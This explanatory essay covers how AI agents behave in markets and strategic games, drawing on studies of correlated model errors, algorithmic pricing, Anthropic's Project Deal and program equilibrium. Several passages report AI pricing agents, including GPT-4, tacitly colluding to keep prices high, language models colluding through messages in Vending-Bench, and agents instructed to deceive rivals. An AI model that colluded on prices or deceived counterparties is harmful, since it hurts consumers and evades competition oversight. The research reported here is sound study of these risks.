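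Errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. If N agents make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and then hardly changes. For the 10,000 AI shoppers who each misjudge a product by about €10, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the error in the average from about 10 cents to about €1, and a correlation of 0.7 raises it to more than €8.

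*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured such correlations in a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is right. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions. The correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy. Markets of 40 copies did no better either.

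Part of the cause was training on human preferences, in which developers teach a model to favour whichever of two answers people preferred. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%. A developer who wants the best single agent would therefore use it, although it makes a crowd of such agents less useful.

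Models from different companies make similar errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. However, the models may have already read about some of the events in training. Two forecasters' errors can also match when neither has made a mistake. If both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical after every toss. People also tend to miss the same trick questions in a quiz. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

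Real markets can be harmed when many traders react alike. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents, but many of today's agents are copies of a few models, so they could also react alike.

Mixing models is one remedy. In the quiz market, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between different small models, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same one, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. Mixing helps when agents judge a question separately. In an asset market, they also respond to one another's forecasts through the price, and a mixture of six models still produced a bubble in about half the runs.

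## How do AI agents behave when they set prices and do business?

A double auction brings many traders together, but in many markets a few sellers watch each other's prices and can change their own at any time. If they all keep prices high, each earns more than it would by competing. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements to keep prices high, so regulators worry that pricing software could have the same effect without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

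### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In a single round of competition, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm used its own program to set its price. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude.

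The pricing programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for each pair of prices the two firms could have charged last period and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimated the profit the program would earn from then on if it charged that price after that pair. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

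In each period, the program finds the row for last period's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps learning. It then sees its profit and corrects the entry it used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on the next period, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Random choices become rarer over time. In the main experiment, they make up about two thirds of choices after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

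Each firm has a short-term incentive to cut its price. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns 33.75 per period if both charge 1.92. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 41 per period as long as the other doesn't react. If both charge 1.47, each earns only about 22.

Suppose that δ is 0.9, α is 0.15, and both firms are charging 1.92. Charging 1.92 for ever is worth 337.5, but one program wrongly values a cut to 1.66 at 350, so it cuts. It earns 41, and the next period starts in a row that records the cut. The other program has its own estimates for that row and may have learned that a low price pays best there, because a rival that has just cut its price often keeps it low. The first program's highest entry in the new row is therefore only, say, 310. The formula lowers the entry for cutting from 350 to 345.5. After four such cuts the entry is below 337.5, and the program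 stops cutting.

The punishment doesn't have to last long. One period with both firms pricing at 1.47 costs a firm about 11.5, more than the gain of about 7 from cutting its price. The programs did learn to punish price cuts for a limited time and then return gradually to their earlier prices.

The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. With three or four firms, the share was lower but still substantial.

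Much of this fits the theory of repeated games, in which selfish players cooperate only if they care enough about the future. In this market, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price only if δ is at least about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the programs' share of the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. In half of the main experiment's sessions, neither program could have gained by changing only its own strategy.

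The programs still fell well short of hyper-rationality. They rarely chose the best response in situations they had seldom met. They also learned slowly, needing 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting. At one price change a minute, that is about 19 months, during which a real firm would lose money by setting random prices.

### Missing a better price

Economists usually call high prices collusion only when firms keep them high because they expect rivals to punish a cut. Prices can also stay high because pricing programs haven't learned that a cut would be profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a rival for cutting them.

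In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) traced the difference to how the programs explore. In Asker's set-up, every estimate in the table starts far too high. A program tries a price, earns less than the estimate, and moves on to another price until its estimates match its experience. Because it never picks at random, it can give up on a good price after trying it at a bad moment, such as when its rival was charging even less.

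To compare the two methods, they simulated firms selling identical products, which cost the firms 1 each, to customers who would pay up to 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price on their list that was above cost. Programs with inflated starting estimates settled at much higher prices. Programs that explored at random but also had a memory and a high δ earned over 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. So the high prices in the 2020 experiment look like collusion, while those in Asker's look like a mistake. Oddly, though, the colluding programs sometimes punished rivals for raising prices too.

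Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concluded that the high profits of programs that operate batteries could come from poor exploration rather than too much sophistication. In simulations for *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated programs exploit those that only seem to collude.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for more capable agents. If prices are high because sellers miss profitable price cuts, better sellers will find those cuts and prices will fall. But if sellers keep prices high by punishing rivals who cut them, greater intelligence may not help buyers at all. Calvano and colleagues found that once their programs had finished learning, even a very clever rival could hardly have exploited them.

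### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same simulated market for 300 periods, without telling it that its competitor was also a computer. In each period, the model saw its costs, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It then wrote new notes and chose a price.

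Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to the higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, compared with 1.47 under competition. An owner who read the two versions would probably not have expected the results to differ this much.

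In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2, 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They concluded that the tendency had persisted despite two years of progress. But GPT-5.2 earned clearly less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied a lot between firms, periods or runs, which looks more like clumsy pricing than stable collusion.

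### Fear of price wars

To find out why GPT-4 kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in its plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then restarted the runs from early periods, replaced the agent's plans with one of these sentences, and let it choose again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore had some effect on prices, but each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

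The agents also reacted to each other's prices. With the first version of the instructions, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other tended to cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. With the second version, it tended to cut by only about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with a system of rewards and punishments.

If so, the punishments were very mild. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. At the stronger of these two rates, the other firm's price would eventually fall by only about 0.05. The firm that cut its price would earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75, so a rational seller would cut. On these figures, the agents feared price wars that their rivals would not have started. However, the rates are averages over mostly ordinary price changes, and the agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut.

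Another test conflicted with the rational model, which predicts that a seller that cares less about the future will collude less, as the Q-learning programs did. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that it is always better to receive profit sooner than later. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the agents' plans became more likely to mention price wars. But the instruction didn't say how much more to value earlier profits, so even a rational agent might have changed its price only a little.

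When one firm used the first version of the instructions and its rival used the second, the rival charged less and earned more. The owner's choice of instructions is therefore a strategic move.

The same problem appeared in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. In equilibrium, both would bid the full value and earn nothing, so any profit they made came at the auctioneer's expense. Agents earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when their instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

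### High prices without collusion

Struski and colleagues warn that high prices may not mean collusion, since the agents in their double auction failed to reach the equilibrium price of $2.00. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average price was $2.33 in the first round and $2.13 in the last. They add that other researchers have treated repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, when the agents may just be anchoring on the last offer they saw.

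Errors don't always favour sellers, though. With GPT-5.4, the average price was $2.00 or less in four of the five rounds. Fish and colleagues had also checked whether GPT-4 could set prices competently without a competitor, and it found the monopoly price in all three runs. That task is easier than pricing against a rival, whose changes can move the best price every period. A more direct test would hide past prices from the agents, so that neither could punish the other. If prices stayed just as high, error would be the better explanation.

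It is harder still to tell the two apart outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence that pricing algorithms may have raised petrol prices in Germany, and Leon Musolff found something similar on Amazon. But Calvano and colleagues note that studies like these usually can't identify the mechanism. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so researchers must infer it from the prices. Knowing the mechanism would help them predict whether better software would bring prices down.

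Businesses already use AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues report that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing. In a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

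### The race to be first

Computer programs did much of the trading in financial markets long before language models could trade. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed that speculators who use Q-learning can also sustain profits above the competitive level. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* attributes this to both "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". These seem similar to the two explanations for high prices in shops.

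Competition between fast programs can be wasteful even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose some news makes a share more valuable, and whoever first buys at the old price gains €100. Two equally fast firms each win half the time, so each expects €50. Either can spend €30 on a faster connection. If only one does, it always wins and keeps €70, while the other gets nothing. If both do, they are equally fast again and each expects €20. Each firm does better by buying the connection, whatever the other does, so rational firms both buy it and each expects €30 less than if neither had.

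Different market rules could help the firms here, though greater intelligence wouldn't. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short time and then execute them together, so an order that arrives slightly earlier would have no advantage.

Speed also leaves people little time to correct a program that follows a bad rule, so a crash like the one in 2010 doesn't require intelligent programs. Suppose a program must sell shares equal to a tenth of all recent trading, whatever the price. Other programs buy the shares and quickly sell them to one another, which increases trading, so the first program sells even faster. The price can fall a long way before anyone works out what is happening.

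### Buying and selling for an owner

Pricing agents and trading programs do a single narrow job. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on more open-ended bargaining over real goods. In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, the company's model Claude ran a small business from its office. For Project Deal, in December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting them.

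In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Nobody had given the agents a bargaining procedure, so the deals are good evidence that current models can find trading partners and agree on prices. However, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The total only adds up the prices paid, so it doesn't measure how much better off people were or show whether each item went to the person who valued it most.

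Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which deals did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times.

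Better bargainers got better prices, but their owners did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. Owners who can't tell a good agent from a bad one have little reason to switch, so competition between agents may work less well than it does for products that people can judge.

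Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This fits simple bargaining models, in which the price depends on what each side will accept, not on how tough it sounds.

If everyone had the better agent, the price advantage would cancel out, as it does for two equally fast trading firms. The extra deals might remain, in which case the money spent on better agents wouldn't all be wasted. We can't tell from Anthropic's market how large either effect would be in a real economy, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, all the agents came from one company, and nobody had much reason to cheat.

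Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices. They report that in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Unlike high prices alone, messages between competitors can leave a record of an agreement, the kind of evidence competition authorities are used to looking for.

### When shoppers have agents too

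*The economics of agents* (Cowen, October 2026) lists predictions by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Collison argues that companies often profit from their customers' bounded rationality, for example by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. A personal agent would compare prices and read the conditions, so he expects companies to gain more from making better products. He has no data yet, and he assumes the agents will act in the customer's interest.

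Not every customer would gain. Suppose a gym has 100 members who pay €10 a month, but 20 of them never come and have forgotten to cancel. Serving each of the other 80 costs €12.50 a month, so the gym just covers its costs. If agents cancel the 20 unused memberships, those 20 people each save €10 a month, but the gym has to raise the price for the remaining members to €12.50.

Cowen expects sellers' agents to collude, perhaps without the sellers intending it, but he expects the collusion to break down, so some prices will rise for a while and then suddenly drop. The experiments support only part of this. The Q-learning programs returned to high prices after each punishment. Their collusion weakened but did not disappear when there were three or four firms, or when an extra firm entered and left the market at random. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested faced the same single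 competitor throughout.

Collusion would matter more if customers used shopping agents. Suppose the agents made customers respond twice as strongly to differences in value for money. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the competitive price would then fall from 1.47 to 1.25, but the monopoly price would fall only from 1.92 to about 1.86. Customers would lose most of these savings if the sellers colluded to charge the monopoly price. The sellers would gain more from colluding, but each would also be more tempted to undercut the other.

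## Does game theory apply to agents that can be copied and can read each other's code?

A seller that undercuts a cartel gains because its rivals find out too late. If the sellers were programs that could read one another's code, they might learn of the price cut before it happened. Game theory usually assumes that players can't see how the others make decisions, that nobody chose the players' goals, and that it's clear how many players there are, but software agents can violate all three assumptions.

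### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for cheating, and 5 and 0 if only one cheats), two rational players who meet only once both cheat. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program that makes the choice. He used John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit this program:

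*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium among players who choose programs that can read each other's code. Unlike in the repeated game, the players don't have to be patient or expect to meet again.

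Cooperation is very fragile when each program cooperates only if the other's code matches its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of such a program, the two versions will defect against each other. Even an extra space could be enough to cause this. Two companies using these programs would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and neither could fix a bug unless the other made the same change.

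### Proofs

A more robust program would consider what the other program does and ignore how it is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it cheats. No other program can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other will too.

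When the program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate, as long as the maximum proof length is large enough. This result is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both copies would cheat.

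Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why the programs cooperate. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, the system can also prove that same statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, a short enough proof exists, and the programs find it and cooperate.

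If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat, two copies of it cheat each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier. This is because the same argument applies to the statement "both programs cheat".

Critch and colleagues conjectured but could not prove that when the suspicious program meets the friendly one, the suspicious one cheats and the friendly one cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, so if the proof system treats both actions alike, swapping the words "cooperate" and "cheat" turns any proof that the friendly program cooperates into a proof that the suspicious one cheats. But the suspicious program would respond to the first proof by cooperating, which contradicts the second. It therefore never finds a proof that the friendly program cooperates, and so it cheats. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization,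 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using a similar swap. It had taken four years to work out one game between two programs of a few lines each. Critch and colleagues had already argued that it makes little sense to describe designers as being in equilibrium if they can't foresee how their programs will play.

### Simulations

Cooper and colleagues note that proofs may be impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead has programs run each other. With a small probability, say 10%, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another inside it, but the chain ends at the first program that cooperates without simulating,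 after nine simulations on average. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

A program that always cheats gets 5 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.4, so it would have done better to cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

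With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many layers of simulation to run. A program can't tell whether it is being simulated, so it can't cooperate only in simulations.

Without shared random numbers, programs cannot achieve some cooperative results. Suppose three pirates have 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off gets 14 unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. One pirate's program runs off three quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs predicts this three quarters of the time and hires a lawyer when it does, but because their random numbers are independent, both hire one only 56% of the time.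 The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get if all cooperated, so cooperation breaks down. Cooper and colleagues show that no other response by the two programs would bring his average down to 10.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that matching programs can sustain many outcomes besides equal cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure at least 1 by cheating, whatever the other does, so any pair of strategies that gives both players at least 1 on average can be a program equilibrium. Suppose the shared program has player 1 cooperate half the time and player 2 all the time. Player 1 then averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 would prefer the 3 it would get if both always cooperated, but if it submits a different program it gets at most 1.

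Each player therefore wants to be the first to publish a program that favours itself. If both publish such programs at once, the texts don't match and each player gets 1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium, since a program that always cheats is a best reply to another that does the same.

The standard theory makes only one prediction for a single round, that both players cheat. If the players submit readable programs, an economist can say only that each will average at least 1. Reducing each player's payoff according to how long its program runs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* does this and still proves an even more general version of Tennenholtz's result.

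Real agents often won't see each other's full code. For example, they may know only that they run on models from the same family. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma with programs that had only partial information about each other. More information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation when successful programs gradually spread through a population.

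### Can language models read strategies?

Language models make these ideas less abstract because they can both write and read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by asking models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

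Cooperation can be the better strategy even if programs sometimes misjudge each other's code. Suppose a program always recognises an honest program but mistakes a dishonest one for honest with probability x. The dishonest program then averages 1 + 4x, which is more than the 3 an honest program gets only if x is above one half. However, the programs in the test were not written to fool anyone, and x could be higher for programs that are.

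In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs against each other over ten rounds and read the opponent's program from the round before. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, so the experiment didn't test how a weak model would do when reading programs written by a much stronger one.

### Choosing an agent's goals

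An owner can also choose what its agent wants. In 1987, the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that a firm's owner may earn more by giving the manager a goal other than profit.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. Each firm has an agent that decides how much to produce. If the agents act as if the unit cost were c₁ and c₂, firm 1's agent will produce half of 12 − c₁ − q₂, where q₂ is the other firm's output. Solving for both firms gives

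q₁ = (12 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

If both agents use the true cost of 2, each firm makes 3⅓ units, the price is 5⅓, and each firm earns about 11.1. An agent that acts as if the cost were 0 maximises revenue and produces more. The rival's agent expects this to lower the price, so it produces less. Firm 1 then earns the following:

| | Firm 2's agent maximises profit | Firm 2's agent maximises revenue |
|---|---|---|
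| Firm 1's agent maximises profit | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Firm 1's agent maximises revenue | 12.4 | 8 |

Each owner earns more with an agent that maximises revenue, whatever the other owner does, so both choose one and each earns 8. Letting the owners choose other costs for their agents to use doesn't change this. Owner 1's best choice is c₁ = −c₂/4 and owner 2's is c₂ = −c₁/4, and both conditions hold only when both costs are 0. The firms earn less as a result, but their customers pay 4 instead of 5⅓.

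An economist could describe each agent well with a utility function, but would be wrong to infer the owner's wishes from it, because neither owner cares about revenue.

The result depends on each agent knowing the other's goal. Suppose firm 2 expects a revenue-maximising agent and produces 4 units. Owner 1 could then earn 9 instead of 8 by secretly telling its agent to maximise profit. If all goals are secret, an owner can't influence the rival by choosing a goal other than profit, so both owners choose profit and each earn 11.1. These firms therefore do worse when their agents' goals are visible, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who benefit from being able to read each other's programs.

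The firms could do better still if their agents read each other's whole programs. Each owner could submit a program that produces 2.5 units if the other program is identical and 10 units otherwise. If both did, the price would be 7 and each firm would earn 12.5, half a monopolist's profit. A firm that submitted a different program would earn nothing at best.

If firms set prices instead of quantities, owners want less aggressive agents, because a high price encourages the rival to raise its own. Suppose each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With a true cost of 2, agents that maximise profit charge about 5.33, and each firm earns 22.2. If owners choose their agents' goals, they have the agents act as if the cost were about 2.45, and each firm earns 23.1. An economist therefore has to know how the firms compete to predict whether their agents will be aggressive.

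Hadfield and Koh call this kind of situation a "preference selection game" and think it could become a race to the bottom when agents bargain. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide €100, and each owner sets the least its agent will accept. Insisting on €60 works well against an agent that will accept €40, but if both insist on €60, there is no deal and the €100 is lost. People have long hired tough negotiators, but an owner may be able to set an AI's goals much more freely than a human negotiator's.

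### How many players are there?

An owner can also change the game by copying its agent. In the quantity market, n independent agents that each maximise profit earn 100/(n + 1)² each, so two agents earn 11.1 each. If one owner replaces its agent with two copies that also compete with each other, the three agents earn 6.25 each, so that owner collects 12.5 and the rival 6.25. If the rival also makes a copy, the four agents earn 4 each and both owners get 8, the same as when they chose revenue-maximising agents.

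An owner always does best with one more copy than its rival, so this version of the game has no equilibrium number of copies. With ten copies each, the owners earn about 2.3 and the price is below 2.5.

But two copies that both maximise their owner's total profit would behave like a single seller. If the two firms' agents merged and maximised the firms' joint profit, the market would have one player and the firms would earn 25 in total. An economist counting the players therefore needs to know which programs share a goal as well as how many are running.

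Treating a group of agents as one player may help with a puzzle that Duclaux and colleagues raise. They cite reports on recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. That looks irrational if each agent is a separate player that gains from continuing, but it makes sense if the group is one player, much as a chess player may give up a pawn. The behaviour alone can't show which description is right, since separate players may also help one another.

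Copying also weakens the threat of punishment, because the owner of an agent that cheats can delete it and start a fresh copy with no record. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will need a system of identity and registration, like the ones that let people and companies own property and go to court. One option is to register each agent to a person who is legally responsible for what it does. But good records may be hard to keep. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which agents can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived agents, but agents with lives of medium length can sometimes sustain it.

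### Copies that choose alike

Suppose two copies of an AI play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and can't see each other's choice. By the usual reasoning, each should cheat. But if the copies receive the same input and use no random numbers, they will make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both cheat and get 1 each.

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do in this position. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by its effects. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so under it the agent should cheat. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice indicates about the other copy. If the copies choose alike with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and cheating is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, about 71%.

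Nash equilibrium fits the causal view because it is defined by whether a player could gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. When two exact copies are in identical situations, one can't change its plan while the other keeps its own. An economist who relies on Nash equilibrium may therefore predict cheating where the copies cooperate.

Copies of today's language models seldom behave identically. Developers usually let a model pick at random among likely continuations, and two copies working for different owners will have read different messages. In the repeat of Vernon Smith's market experiment, buyers and sellers running on GPT-5.4 mini bargained quite differently, although their roles were symmetric. The chance that two copies make the same choice therefore depends on the task, and an economist would have to measure it.

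### Markets or one organisation?

If copies can share a goal, it isn't clear why they should trade with each other. In 1937, Ronald Coase raised a similar question about people when he asked why so much work takes place inside firms, where managers give instructions, if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract, so a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

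Suppose buying any task from outside adds €40 in search and contract costs, while coordinating the nth task inside the firm costs €n. The firm does 40 tasks itself. If AI halves both costs, the firm still does 40, because the 40th task now costs €20 either way. If AI cuts internal costs by 90% and market costs by half, the firm does 200 tasks. If the cuts are reversed, it does only 8. Cheaper coordination can therefore make firms much larger or much smaller, depending on which cost falls further.

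Hadfield and Koh give several reasons why internal costs might fall further. AIs can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to build them not to shirk, so a firm would need to supervise them less. An AI's work also produces data that can improve every copy in the firm. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

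AI could also make outsiders easier to deal with. Agents can compare suppliers easily, and strangers that can read each other's code might trust each other in a single deal without a long relationship. Inside a firm, AIs may not share the owner's goal as fully as the owner hopes. Developers often train them on narrow targets, such as the number of customers served, so two agents in the same company could still work against each other.

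One remedy is to bring some market features into the firm. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2022 study by Haupt and colleagues in which AI agents that learned by trial and error cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. The boundary of the firm may matter less than Coase supposed if agents in one company sign contracts and pay one another, while agents in different companies run on the same model and read each other's code.

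### Finding an equilibrium

Even when an economist knows the players, their goals and what they can see, the players have to find an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose at random. His proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

In the game of the fugitive and the three bridges, a computer can check every combination of the sets of bridges the two players might use. Each player has 7 possible sets, so there are 49 combinations. With 30 options per player, there are about as many combinations as in the earlier example of choosing among 60 projects, so a faster computer again helps only a little.

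Cleverer methods exist, but in 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave strong evidence that none is fast for all games. They proved that a method that quickly found a Nash equilibrium in every game would also quickly solve every problem in a family called PPAD. These problems resemble starting at one end of a path that never branches and looking for the other end. The other end must exist, and each step is easy, but the path may be too long to follow. Nobody has proved that a fast method for all games is impossible, but most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

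The result applies to the hardest games, and many games that economists use are easy to solve. The quantity market can be solved with two lines of algebra, and computers can quickly solve two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A hyper-rational agent could solve the hard games too, but a superintelligence has limited computing power, so it might never find an equilibrium of a large enough hard game. And if several superintelligences each found a different equilibrium, their plans might be incompatible.

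Economists can reply that nobody needs to calculate an equilibrium. *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003) explains that economists often interpret it as a steady state in which all players have correct expectations about each other. The players in Nagel's guessing game moved towards one just by adjusting to past results. But in some games, agents that adjust in simple ways will probably keep changing their behaviour for a very long time. If simple adjustments always led to a Nash equilibrium within a reasonable time, a computer could find one quickly by simulating the players, and computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

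Economists could instead predict a correlated equilibrium, which is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared signal suggests an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way. Computers can find such an equilibrium quickly when they can list all the outcomes of the game, and some simple learning rules lead players towards one over time. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and there are usually many others, so the prediction is less precise.

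## Which AI agents will competition favour?

Agents that can't work out an equilibrium may still end up near one, because competition favours some kinds of behaviour over others. Firms that make money grow, while those that keep losing it close. Economists have long used this process, called market selection, to defend the rational-agent model. It might also help predict which kinds of AI agent will become common.

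### Profit without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned well. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course.

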